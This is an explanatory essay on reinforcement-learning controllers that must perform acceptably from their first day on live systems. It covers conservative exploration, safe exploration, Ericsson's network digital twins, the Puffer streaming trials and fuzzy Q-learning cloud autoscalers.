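# Learning controllers that must work from the first deployment, without a simulator or test environment

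## Why some systems must be learned while they run

A learning controller is a program that reads the state of a system at intervals, changes the system's settings, and uses the results to improve how it chooses them. Engineers usually train such a controller on a simulator or a test installation, where mistakes do no harm, and then connect it to the real system. This doesn't work for systems such as a busy database, a mobile network, a cooling plant or the participants in a clinical trial, because no available copy behaves enough like the real thing. The controller then has to learn on the live system while it is in use, and perform acceptably from the first day.

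### The control loop

Every few minutes, the boiler controller in a block of flats might read the outdoor temperature, the temperature of the water coming back from the radiators, and the hour. These readings make up the state. The controller then picks an action, which is how hot to send the water out. The reward is a single number calculated from the gas burned and how warm the flats are (say, minus the cost of the gas, minus a penalty for every flat below 19°C). The policy is the rule that leads from states to actions. An installer's policy might be "below 5°C outside, send water at 65°C". This is an example of a baseline controller, which is whatever rules, default settings or human practice run the system before a learner is installed.

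Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy from experience of this loop. This is hard because actions affect more than the next reward. A boiler that idles through the evening saves gas immediately but leaves the walls cold at dawn, so the learner has to link the cold morning to the previous evening's actions. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). The learner has to find a policy that earns a large total reward over time without knowing p.

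A contextual bandit is a simpler problem in which choices don't affect later situations. If the flats returned to the same temperature every midnight and the controller chose one setting a day based on the weather forecast, today's choice would affect only today's reward. The learner would only have to estimate how well each setting does under each forecast.

Either way, the controller needs to explore, which means taking an action to learn its effect rather than because it looks best. If the installer never sent water out below 60°C in January, the records don't show whether 55°C would heat the flats equally well with less gas. The direct way to find out is to try 55°C on a January night with people at home.

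### Why there may be no copy to practise on

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) attributes the slow uptake of reinforcement learning to the gap between research set-ups and real systems, which rarely come with a good simulator. Some systems are too complex to model properly, and the paper gives data-centre cooling plants as an example. Others vary too much, such as a robot arm that may have to assemble arbitrary objects, since nobody can model every object. Pumps also wear and pipes clog out of sight, so two plants built from the same drawings come to behave differently.

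People are even harder to simulate, because they react to what the controller does. A replay of last week's requests shows what users did under last week's settings, not what they would have done under different ones. Even where good records exist, a hospital or bank may not have the right to share them with the simulator's developers.

In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) studied a research factory's heating network at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with a boiler, heat storage and two gas engines that produce heat and electricity. They report that manufacturers often do not disclose the control logic inside their components, so a modeller has to guess how a device will respond to a command. Building and validating a detailed simulator also takes substantial effort, and some of that work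 must be repeated whenever equipment ages, the owner adds a component or the tariff changes.

As Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe the problem, a learner without a copy of the system must do all its exploring on the real one, and often only one exists. It has to act safely and perform reasonably throughout, which limits exploration, so the logs cover little of what the system can do. Owners usually set a minimum level of performance before they grant access, so the paper proposes measuring how well a policy performs when trained only on the existing controller's logs. It lists nine challenges, most of which were still present in Darmstadt seven years later.

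| Challenge in the 2019 list | What Lademann and colleagues report in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training from fixed logs | Still ahead: the controller trained in simulation, and the team plans to try logs |
| Learning on the real system from few samples | Also ahead; it looks feasible to the team, given safe exploration |
| Large, continuous ranges of states and actions | Three choices for each of four devices, 81 combinations in all, at some cost in achievable savings |
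| Safety constraints | A fallback restores the old rules when the buffer tank leaves its temperature limits |
| Hidden or drifting state | Three sensors per tank do not reveal how much heat it holds |
| Unclear or conflicting rewards | Cost, supply and wear need relative weights, with the old rules as the reference |
| Explanations for operators | The learner left one engine off entirely, a habit operators may not accept |
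| Decisions in real time | Little pressure at one decision every three minutes |
| Delays | Savings from stored heat arrive long after the decision to store it |

The Darmstadt results also show the limits of testing on a partial copy of the system. The team had calibrated its simulator on real data, to within about 6% of measured electricity and 5% of measured gas over two days. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller's operating cost was 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rules, and it held the supply temperature slightly closer to its target. Over three days on the real network, it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3 for the rules, and its shortfall from the target temperature was 3.5 degrees against 1.1. Three days from different starting states are thin evidence for a cost difference of 0.3 cents, but the temperature difference is probably too large for the starting states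 to explain.

### A condition one can check

"Works from the first deployment" needs a meaning that somebody could test. A workable one is that, from the first day, the learner performs no worse than the baseline controller by more than a stated margin. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this as a formula. For every time t,

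E[r₁ + … + r_t under the learner's policies] ≥ (1 − α) × E[r₁ + … + r_t under the baseline],

where E stands for the expected value and α is the margin, for example 0.05.

They considered and rejected some more obvious tests. Comparing the rewards that actually occur sounds stricter, but even the best possible policy would sometimes fail through bad luck, and an allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of t. Comparing each policy's long-run average is too lenient, because a policy can have a good long-run average despite a terrible first week.

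Before each stretch of operation, the algorithm computes an ambitious policy and uses pessimistic estimates to check whether running it would keep the inequality true. If the check fails, it runs the baseline instead. In the bandit case with α at 5%, 19 baseline decisions create enough margin for one decision that earns nothing, because 19 is 95% of 20. In full reinforcement learning, an experiment may leave the system in a worse state than the baseline would have reached (cold walls, in the boiler's case), so returning to the baseline may not restore the margin immediately.

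A cumulative budget also lets a controller perform badly in one episode if it did well in earlier ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by requiring, with high probability, that the expected reward in every episode stay within a margin κ of the baseline's. At each step, the method follows the baseline policy with some probability and an exploratory policy otherwise, and it adjusts that probability as its estimates improve. The paper proves that the constraint adds a loss that does not grow with the number of episodes but does scale with 1/κ², so halving the margin quadruples it. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and the experiments are synthetic.

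An owner cannot observe an expected value directly and has to estimate it from data collected over a period. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) treats the case where a manager checks the condition only at set times, such as every few days. A usable condition for a live system therefore specifies the measure, the margin, the checking interval and the comparator, which is the controller the learner is measured against. The choice of measure matters a good deal. The Darmstadt controller would pass with a 5% margin on cost alone, since its cost was 3.6% above that of the rules, but it missed the supply temperature target by three times as much as the rules did.

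### What trial and error costs

The simplest exploring learner usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one. If it decides every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day. If 10% of those are random, it takes about 29 random actions a day, and if one random action in 50 causes an outage, it causes about four outages a week.

Each decision in this example is 99.8% safe, but the chance of a first week without an outage is under 2%. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) point out in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that a learner that is only very likely to be safe at each step is certain to do something dangerous over a long enough run. They require safety over the whole run instead.

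Exploring less often spreads the outages over a longer period but doesn't reduce the number needed to learn the same amount. With 1% random actions, an outage occurs about every 17 days, but the learner gathers evidence a tenth as fast as it does with 10%. Suppose it tries 20 settings ten times each in ten kinds of weather. That takes 2,000 random actions and, at one outage per 50 random actions, causes 40 outages, whether it takes ten weeks at 10% or nearly two years at 1%. A learner that recognises bad settings and stops trying them will cause far fewer outages, but it will still cause one for each bad setting it discovers.

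These outages can also occur without violating the previous section's condition. If each outage eliminates an hour of reward, or 12 decisions' worth, the expected daily loss is about 7 decisions' worth out of 288, or 2.4%, which is well within a 5% margin. Yet about one day in nine would have two or more outages and lose at least 8%. Because an average can hide harm that an owner would never accept, there is good reason to count violations of each safety limit separately from the reward, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues do.

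All of this assumes that the system comes back after an outage. Garcelon and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof, where the system can get from any state to any other in finite expected time under any policy, and so can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel had already objected in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems violate this assumption and would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

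### Two systems that look the same

No learner can tell from past responses alone whether an untried action would be a mistake that can't be undone. Suppose the boilers in North House and South House have responded identically to every setting anyone has used. They differ only in what would happen if the pump were switched off overnight in winter, which nobody has tried. In North House this would save a good deal of money, but in South House an exposed pipe would freeze and burst.

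Suppose the same learner runs in both houses. Its choices depend on what it has observed and perhaps on random draws. Until the first night with the pump off, the two houses produce the same observations, so the probability p that the learner ever tries a night with the pump off is the same in both. This p is the probability of a burst pipe in South House and of finding the saving in North House. Requiring p = 0 in South House therefore makes p = 0 in North House too. More data on the familiar settings won't help, because both houses generate the same data. A cleverer algorithm won't help either, because the argument applies to any algorithm.

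Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". A learner that must never cause harm can therefore improve only under an assumption that links untried actions to tried ones. Studies of safe exploration differ mainly in which assumption they use.

Roderick and colleagues use analogy, and give the example of a tightrope walker who practises a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The learner starts with a set of actions known to be safe and, for each pair of situations, a limit on how much the probabilities of corresponding outcomes can differ. Between the low rope and the high one that limit is zero, so every step on the low rope is evidence about the high one. For the boiler, an engineer might stop the pump for ten minutes on a mild night and use the result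 to work out the cooling rate on a cold night. The guarantee depends on these limits being correct, which the learner has to assume.

Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor, such as a human operator. They score the learner by its chance of surviving the whole run, which is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They assume that advice transfers between similar situations, so that using in situation x the mentor's action from situation x′ lowers the chance of survival by at most a constant times the distance between the two. They prove that even under this assumption, in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly avoid it. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless, then the learner's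 total extra risk and its rate of asking both fall towards zero as the run gets longer. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), also has the learner act alone in familiar states and ask in the rest. Both results guarantee that the learner is nearly as safe as the mentor, but not that it will find the saving in North House if the mentor would never switch off the pump.

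The same trade-off between assumptions and guarantees appears across the wider field. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates what each family of methods must know beforehand and what it guarantees. Reinforcement learning without a model of the system needs little prior knowledge but a lot of data, and it has no built-in guarantee. Methods that start from a stated prior over how the system behaves can offer probabilistic limits on constraint violations, as long as the prior is right.

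### Stabilising a system without prior knowledge

One result from control theory seems to contradict all this. Ho and Doyle (2020), in *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge*, give a controller that stabilises an unknown system with no initial data and no estimate of the disturbances. The system has the form

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + u_t + w_t,

where x is the deviation from target, u the controller's input, w a bounded disturbance and A an unknown matrix. At each step the controller writes the current state as a combination of states it has seen before, combines what happened after those states in the same proportions, and applies the input that would cancel the result.

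A system with a single variable is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose A is 3, so that any deviation triples at each step without control, and the deviation starts at 1. The controller has no data yet, so it does nothing. The deviation triples to 3, and a disturbance of 0.5 raises it to 3.5. Having observed only that 1 became 3.5, the controller predicts that 3.5 will become 12.25 and applies an input of −12.25. Without that input, the deviation would have been 10.5, so it ends up at −1.75. The larger swing provides better data, because it shows that 3.5 would have exactly tripled. If no further disturbance arrives, the next input brings the deviation to zero. Ho and Doyle prove that such bad steps are finite in number, because each one provides enough data for the controller to prevent similar ones. In 1,000 simulations with random three-variable systems, the controller consistently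 stabilized the system after about ten steps.

"No prior knowledge" here means that the system's parameters are unknown, but its form is still known to be linear. This provides the link needed in the two-boiler argument, because a linear system's response to a large deviation is a scaled-up version of its response to a small one. The controller can also measure every variable and push each one directly and without limit, so it can recover from any state, but none of these assumptions holds for a frozen pipe.

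The system can also deviate too far before it settles. In the worked example, the deviation rose to 3.5 times its starting value, which would already have tripped a plant with a limit of 3. The proven worst-case bound is far looser, because it contains a factor raised to the power of the number of possible bad steps, and the bound on that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Part of this is unavoidable. In *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Hazan (2020) prove that for any controller that starts without a stabilising policy, there is some linear system on which its control cost during start-up is exponential in the size of the system, even without disturbances. The state grows faster than the controller gains information. Their own algorithm begins by injecting large inputs to identify the system, which an owner would be very reluctant to allow on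 the first day.

A controller can probe the system more gently if it gives up the guarantee about where the system will end up. *Control-Oriented Learning on the Fly* (Ornik, Israel and Topcu, 2017) considers an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing and must learn how it now handles within a single flight. The controller adds small "wiggles" to its inputs, estimates the local response, and steers in whichever direction looks best at that moment. It assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the inputs enter them linearly. The paper describes an exact solution of the full problem as likely impossible, and shows how the direction that looks best can lead into a trap that nobody could have foreseen.

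### What stands in for prior training

The mathematics leaves open where a usable assumption comes from. Engineers who put learners on live systems have drawn it from a handful of sources:

- operators' rules, which already keep the system running and give the learner somewhere to start;
- logs of the baseline controller, from which a policy can learn before it acts, as far as the logs reach;
- a fallback, a simple trusted policy that takes over when the learner nears a limit, provided that it can still rescue the system from there;
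- a cautious search outward from settings already known to be safe, on the assumption that neighbouring settings behave alike;
- a language model's general knowledge of similar systems, which may or may not hold for this one.

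## Network control: training on a copy or in the field

Equipment makers and researchers have built several copies of mobile networks, which makes these networks a good case for checking whether a usable copy is really out of reach. The copies range from a simple Python simulator to real base-station software with artificial users. A few controllers trained on such copies later changed settings for real subscribers.

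### What a network controller sets

A mobile network consists of cells, each of which covers an area from one antenna on one frequency band. An idle phone chooses its own cell, so the operator can only steer it through thresholds and offsets that the base stations broadcast. *Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule for two cells of equal priority. The phone adds a margin to the signal strength of its current cell, subtracts an offset from the neighbour's, and moves if the neighbour ranks higher for a set time. The paper's values for the Brazilian city of Petrópolis are a 3 dB margin and a 14 dB offset, so the neighbour's signal must be more than 17 dB stronger, or about 50 times the power. A smaller offset sends more phones to the neighbour, which helps if that cell has spare capacity but hurts if it is already full.

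A controller can also decide how much traffic to admit. Software updates can wait for hours, so it might hold them back at lunchtime and let them through later. It can also adjust radio parameters, such as transmission power and the tilt of each antenna. Changing these in one cell affects reception in neighbouring cells too, so the best settings for each cell depend on those of its neighbours.

Each base station also runs a scheduler, a program that shares out the radio link among devices from moment to moment. Vendors keep these programs secret, and Chinchali, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Cellular Network Traffic Scheduling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it infeasible to model them. User behaviour is no easier to model, because commuting, sports events and holidays shift the load. Applications also change the load when they react to congestion. For example, a video player requests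 smaller files when a link slows.

### Ericsson's digital twins

*AI: enhancing customer experience in a complex 5G world*, from the equipment maker Ericsson, proposes keeping erratic early exploration away from subscribers. The learner first explores a digital twin, a separate system that mimics the live network. It then continues to learn on the live network, exploring as much as the operator allows. The twin can be an emulator, which contains a partial replica of the actual network and gives accurate results but requires a lot of data processing, or a simulator, which models hypothetical networks and captures general trade-offs.

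Ericsson tried both approaches on live networks. For the Spanish operator MásMóvil, a learner trained on a simulator adjusted antenna tilt in 127 cells in Malaga. It made eight rounds of small changes over five weeks and learned from the results. Busy-hour download speeds rose by 12%, with a similar volume of traffic. Eight rounds in 127 cells is at most about 1,000 changes, so most of the learner's policy probably came from the simulator.

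For Swisscom, the learner calculated transmission power for 100 Swiss cells entirely on an emulator, and Ericsson applied the final values directly. Power fell by 10% and download speeds rose by 12%. A further round of power and tilt changes brought the total power reduction to 20%, with download speeds 5.5% above the starting level.

These trials are good evidence that a copy can produce settings that work in the field. They're weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because the figures are the vendor's own before-and-after comparisons. Ericsson monitored the other 140 cells in Malaga as a benchmark but gives no results for them, so a seasonal change in traffic could account for part of the gain. Neither trial included a learner without a twin, so they don't show how much harm the twin prevented.

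Ericsson's *Accelerating reinforcement learning for intent-based RAN optimization* describes additional precautions for controlling a radio access network (RAN), the part of the network that connects phones to base stations. The learner trains on logs, a guardrail blocks unsafe actions, and the operator can combine the learner's recommendations with those of a baseline controller. Ericsson tested this on its in-house 5G emulator. The first logs came from a program that took random actions for several days, which an operator would be very unlikely to allow on a live network.

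### Real software with artificial users

Le and Nikaein (2023) argue in *RAN Simulator Is NOT What You Need* that simulators handle data packets differently from real base-station software. They built Twin5G, which trains a learner on the real software instead. The learner's task was to give camera-carrying factory vehicles a steady 20 megabits per second with a round-trip delay of 50 milliseconds.

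Real software can't pause while a learner computes an action, so the network changes after the learner reads its state but before the action takes effect. Le and Nikaein therefore aimed to cut the whole loop to under 2 milliseconds and ran training in a separate background process. When they deliberately slowed the loop to 10 milliseconds, the learner trained so badly that they left that version out of the final test.

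The Twin5G paper measures the effect of a modelling error by using a "simulator" that differs from the real software in one way. A base station chooses how densely to pack data into the radio signal, and denser packing carries more data but causes more errors. The real software bases this choice on the observed error rate, while the simulator uses settings from the mobile standards. A policy trained in the simulator did worse on the real software. Twin5G beat both this policy and a standard learner, and the paper reports gains of 16% in service quality and 19% in predictability, meaning how well training results forecast test results.

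The title of this three-page demonstration overstates its disagreement with Ericsson. Twin5G is also a partial copy. Its base-station software is real, but the traffic and radio conditions are artificial, and the final test used the same artificial conditions as the training. Le and Nikaein leave errors in the artificial traffic and radio conditions to future work. Their result supports using real components wherever possible, but they didn't test learning on live subscribers.

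### What a simulator saves and what it costs

*A Framework for dynamically meeting performance objectives on a service mesh* (Shahab Samani and Stadler, 2023) measured the trade-off in a laboratory at KTH in Stockholm. The study used a service mesh, a set of small programs that pass requests to one another to provide an online service. In the main scenarios, the controller chose every five seconds how to divide requests between two servers and what fraction to refuse. The objective in the first scenario was to serve as many requests as possible without exceeding a response-time limit.

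Training on the testbed, a small real installation for experiments, would take an estimated 2,499 hours, or about 15 weeks, including the search for good training settings. Training on a simulator takes about an hour, plus 28 hours of measurements to build the simulator, which is 86 times faster in total.

The paper reports a loss of 0.11 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. The score at each step is the reward the agent earned divided by the highest reward any allowed action would have earned, so an agent that earns 16 when the best action would earn 20 scores 0.8. The final score is the average over many steps, and 1 means the agent chose the best action every time. An earlier version of the study, *Dynamically meeting performance objectives for multiple services on a service mesh* (2022), reports a score below 0.59 for random actions, so 0.11 is about a quarter of the distance between random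 and perfect control.

Shahab Samani and Stadler trained a policy on the simulator and tested it on both the simulator and the testbed. With a load pattern that it had not met in training, the policy scored 0.95, 0.91 and 0.98 on the simulator in the first three scenarios, and 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80 on the testbed, an average drop of 0.11. This drop doesn't compare training on the simulator with training on the testbed, because they report no agent trained on the testbed. How an agent trained there for 15 weeks would have scored is unknown. The scale also depends on the simulator, which supplies the estimate of the best possible reward, and a few testbed scores came out above 1 because that estimate was wrong.

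The scale also leaves out the requests refused while collecting data for the simulator. The 2022 experiment ran random actions on the testbed for 45,343 steps. The refusal rates came from six evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, so on average the system turned away half of all requests for two and a half days. That is harmless in a laboratory, but the owner of a live service would have to build the simulator from the baseline controller's logs. Those logs cover far fewer settings, so the drop in performance could be much larger than 0.11.

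### Agents that never left the simulator

Chinchali and colleagues wanted a mobile network to carry more delay-tolerant data, such as software updates, without slowing down other users. They ruled out modeling the secret scheduler and instead built a simulator from four weeks of records from ten cells in Melbourne. It replays the recorded daily pattern of congestion and adds the load the controller admits. A second model, fitted to the same records, predicts download speeds from congestion with a median error of 11.4%.

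Chinchali and colleagues trained the agent on 19 recorded days from individual cells and tested it on eight others. With a reward that favoured the extra data, the network carried a median of 14.7% more data. On one day in a typical cell, the agent scheduled about twice as much as a simple rule that filled any capacity forecast to be spare. Both the extra traffic and the harm to other users were predictions of the fitted model. The live experiments were short downloads, which confirmed that congestion rises during a transfer and settles afterwards. They left deployment to future work.

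The cell-selection agent in *Cells on Autopilot* never controlled a live network either. Illian and colleagues trained it in a simulator with real antenna positions from a Brazilian operator, simplified radio physics and 500 stationary phones. The agent began with the conventional settings and learned to adjust six parameters. In new simulated scenarios, the best version raised median throughput by 167% over the conventional settings. A gain that large from six parameters is reason to doubt the simulator as well as the settings. The agent kept most of its advantage in tests with moving phones and in a different district, but all of these tests used the same radio model.

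| Controller | Trained on | Tested on | Controlled a live network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna tilt in Malaga (Ericsson) | Simulator, then the live network | 127 live cells | Yes, for five weeks |
| Transmission power in Switzerland (Ericsson) | Emulator | 100 live cells | Its final settings went live |
| Factory video links (Le and Nikaein) | Real software, artificial traffic and radio conditions | The same set-up with several links at once | No |
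| Request routing (Shahab Samani and Stadler) | Simulator fitted to testbed data | Simulator and testbed | No |
| Delay-tolerant traffic (Chinchali and colleagues) | Simulator fitted to network records | Held-out days on that simulator | No |
| Cell selection (Illian and colleagues) | Simulator | New scenarios on that simulator | No |

### When the copy favours the wrong controller

The best data on how misleading a copy can be come from video streaming, where researchers could randomise real users. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several quality levels. An algorithm picks the level for each chunk, and playback stalls if that level is too high for the connection.

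For *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) ran a free television website called Puffer and randomly assigned each session to one of five algorithms, without telling the viewer which. They analysed nearly 459,000 streams. They also ran the algorithms on an emulator that replayed recorded network speeds. On the emulator, Pensieve, an algorithm trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, stalled least. A planning algorithm gave the best picture, and a simple rule based on how much video the player had in reserve fell in between. With real viewers, the simple rule stalled less than the planner at about the same picture quality. It also gave a better picture than Pensieve, with no detectable difference in stalling.

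Yan and colleagues then trained one version of their own algorithm, Fugu, on emulator data and another on data from the live website, a comparison missing from the service-mesh study. Fugu uses a neural network to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional planner then picks the quality level. The emulator-trained version did worse with real viewers than every other algorithm, and they call its performance "horrible". The live-trained version stalled 0.12% of the time, compared with 0.19% for the simple rule, and had a slightly better picture. Because the network only had to learn to predict, it could train on records of ordinary viewing, without random actions.

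In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) used Puffer's data to explain why replaying recorded speeds gives inaccurate predictions. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that requests small chunks tends to record lower speeds than one that requests large chunks over the same line. A simulator that replays those speeds for a different algorithm therefore includes the old algorithm's effect on them. When they tuned an existing algorithm, BOLA1, a conventional replay simulator predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as much as the simple rule, but on the live site it stalled 0.7 times as much.

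CausalSim instead estimates the hidden condition of the line. It relies on random assignment, which gives every algorithm the same mix of lines on average, so a correct estimate should give no information about which algorithm was running. It predicted that the simple rule would stall 58% more than the tuned BOLA1; in live use, the rule stalled 43% more. CausalSim got the order wrong for two versions of BOLA that performed almost equally.

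### Testing a copy before training on it

Li, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks*, ask how to measure the gap between a simulator and a real network. They can't measure it in their example, because their "real" network is the same simulator with random noise added to the traffic. A more practical check, suggested by the Puffer results, is to take two controllers that have already run on the live system, run both on the copy, and see whether they rank in the same order.

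A test of whether the copy ranks controllers correctly should use controllers that act differently, because Alomar and colleagues found that conventional simulators did well when the old and new algorithms made similar choices and got worse as the choices diverged. The controllers' live results should also differ by more than chance would explain. On Puffer, even a year of viewing per algorithm was too little to detect a 20% difference in stalling. The test should include several pairs of controllers, since a copy with no predictive value would order a single pair correctly half the time but would order four independent pairs correctly only one time in 16.

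Operators often have the records needed to check a simulator. Illian and colleagues report live measurements from 15 cells under two sets of cell-selection parameters, and speeds per user differed by up to a factor of two in some cells. Running both sets through their simulator would show whether it ranks the better set higher, and in the right cells. However, their evaluation compares the agent only with the better set.

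A copy can rank controllers correctly on average and still miss the failures that an owner cares about most. Only 3% of Puffer's streams stalled, and slow connections made up 16% of viewing time but 82% of stalls. An emulator built mainly from good connections could match the average speed and leave out most of the stalls. So the second check is to recreate known incidents from the live records in the copy, with the same state and settings, and see whether it fails in the same way. Both checks would work equally well for a cloned database or a simulator for comparing autoscalers.

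A policy trained on a copy that passes both checks still may not transfer to the real network. A learner searches for whatever scores best on the copy, including settings that neither known controller used, and some of those will score well only because the copy is wrong. This may be why the Darmstadt controller beat the old rules in simulation but not on the real heating network. The records also lack failures that nobody has yet caused, such as the burst pipe in South House. An operator whose copy passes both checks has good reason to start from the policy trained on it, but should still introduce the changes in small steps and measure after each one, as Ericsson did in Malaga.

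## A cloud autoscaler that starts from operators' rules

When engineers have no copy of a system good enough to train on, they can still use the knowledge of the people who run it. Operators often follow rules of thumb, such as "if demand is high and responses are slow, add two machines". In 2015 a group of software researchers built an autoscaler, a program that rents more virtual machines for an online service when demand rises and releases them when it falls, that can start from such rules and revise them while it runs. It turned words like "high" and "slow" into numbers using fuzzy control, a method engineers had tried on cement kilns in the late 1970s.

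### Rules from the cement works

A cement kiln is a long rotating furnace that bakes ground rock into hard lumps called clinker. By 1980 computers controlled other parts of many cement plants, but very few kilns. UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a paper that an engineer from the Danish equipment maker F.L. Smidth presented at a United Nations seminar in Beijing, gives three reasons: nobody could measure the hottest zone directly, its condition showed in the clinker only after a long delay, and the heat flows were too complicated to model well. A later patent, *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*, calls the results of the first model-based controllers "rather disappointing".

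Human operators ran kilns by watching the burning zone, the load on the motor that turns the kiln and a few laboratory tests, and some of them wrote down what to do. *Fuzzy Supervisory Control* (Jantzen, 1998) reprints part of a 1972 textbook for kiln operators. If the burning zone and the back of the kiln are at normal temperatures but oxygen is low, the operator should reduce the fuel slightly. If all three readings are normal, the operator should do nothing.

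Jantzen traces the first fuzzy kiln controller to these rules and to a 1974 experiment in which Assilian and Mamdani used similar rules to run a steam engine. The first kiln trials took place at a cement plant in 1978, according to *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process*, and a Swedish pulp mill installed a version of the controller for its lime kiln a year later.

The difficulty in programming such rules is that "high" has no sharp edge. If a program treats every reading above some threshold as high, its output jumps when the reading crosses the threshold. A fuzzy set instead gives each reading a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so a reading can be mostly "high" and slightly "OK". F.L. Smidth's simplified example uses two readings. One is the unreacted lime in the clinker, which is high when the kiln has been too cold. The other is the trend in the motor's load,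 which usually falls as the burning zone cools. Three sets for each reading give nine situations, each with its own change in fuel, in litres per hour:

| | Load rising | Load steady | Load falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lime high | 0 | +150 | +300 |
| Lime OK | −150 | 0 | +150 |
| Lime low | −300 | −150 | 0 |

In the worked example, the lime reading is "high" to degree 0.85 and "OK" to degree 0.07, while the load is "steady" to degree 0.75 and "falling" to degree 0.08. Each rule fires to the degree of its weaker condition, so the rule for high lime and steady load fires at 0.75 and contributes 0.75 × 150, or about 113 litres per hour. High lime with a falling load adds 24 litres and OK lime with a falling load adds 11, for a total of 148 litres per hour. The total changes gradually as the readings change.

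The F.L. Smidth engineer wrote that the computer was "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator, but could take over much of the routine work. Matching the operator is a good result for a controller that must work from its first day, and this one needed no training data. Plants began trying controllers with predictive models and machine learning around 2001, but many companies have since returned to the "more robust" fuzzy logic, according to World Cement's *high level control in cement production*. A fuzzy controller of this kind can't improve, however, because its rules stay as the engineers wrote them.

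### Adding learning to the rules

In *Self-Learning Cloud Controllers*, Jamshidi, Sharifloo and colleagues (2015) added learning to a fuzzy autoscaler to create FQL4KE, short for "fuzzy Q-learning for knowledge evolution". Its inputs are the workload (low, medium or high) and the average response time (good, OK or bad). This again gives nine situations, with one rule for each. Each rule's conclusion is a change in the number of virtual machines, from −2 to +2.

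In an ordinary fuzzy controller, an operator chooses one action as the conclusion of each rule. FQL4KE considers all five possible actions for each rule and stores a number for each, 45 in total. Each number estimates the total future reward after taking that action in the rule's situation, with later rewards counting for less. FQL4KE learns these numbers from experience by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't need a model of the service.

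The reward comes from a utility score U, which has three parts:

U = w₁ × (throughput / maximum throughput) + w₂ × (1 − machines / maximum machines) + w₃ × (1 − H)

H penalizes slow responses. It is 0 when the response time is within its target and rises linearly to 1 at twice the target. The reward is the change in U since the previous step. Jamshidi and colleagues present the three weights as the only thing a user has to specify, but these weights determine how the controller trades extra machines against slower responses. With equal weights of 1 and a maximum of seven machines, adding one machine lowers U by 1/7, as much as letting the response time run 14% over its target. An operator who would rather rent a machine than accept that delay needs different weights.

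At each step, FQL4KE does the following:

1. It works out how strongly each rule fires.
2. For each firing rule, it picks the conclusion with the highest stored value or, with probability ε, a random one.
3. It averages these conclusions, weighted by how strongly their rules fire, and rounds to a whole number of machines.
4. It makes the change, waits for the effect and calculates the reward.
5. It adjusts the stored values of the conclusions it used, each in proportion to how strongly its rule fired.

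### One step in numbers

Suppose the workload is "high" to degree 0.7 and "medium" to degree 0.3, and the response time is entirely "bad". Two rules then apply, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. If the action selected for the first is to add two machines and for the second to add one, the weighted average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. The service goes from three machines to five.

Suppose throughput rises from 60% to 80% of its maximum and response time falls from 1.8 times its target to within the target. With equal weights, the utility gains 0.20 from throughput and 0.80 from response time, and loses 2/7 (about 0.29) for the two extra machines, so the reward is 0.71.

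The controller compares this outcome with what it had predicted. Suppose it had stored 0.40 for +2 in the first rule and 0.20 for +1 in the second. Its prediction was then 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.34. Suppose also that the best stored values for the new situation average 0.50. With a discount of 0.8, this future reward counts as 0.40, so the error is

0.71 + 0.40 − 0.34 = 0.77.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first value rises by 0.1 × 0.77 × 0.7, from 0.40 to about 0.45. The second rises by 0.1 × 0.77 × 0.3, from 0.20 to about 0.22. If every value in the table had started at zero, the error would have been 0.71 and the first value would have risen from 0 to about 0.05.

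The example also shows two ways this learner can credit the wrong action. The second rule picked +1, but the service received two machines, so the learner credited +1 with a result that adding one machine might not have produced. More seriously, if demand had dropped by itself while the machines were starting, the reward would have been high whatever the controller had done. This is a real risk in the cloud because, although FQL4KE took readings every ten seconds, a new machine on Microsoft's Azure platform took eight to nine minutes to start and an old one took two to three minutes to remove.

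### An empty table or the operators' rules

Jamshidi and colleagues claim that FQL4KE can start with no rules. This is true in the narrow sense that the algorithm runs with all 45 values at zero. But with every value equal, the controller has no basis for preferring one action to another. It has to learn by trial, and some of the trials will remove two machines from a busy service.

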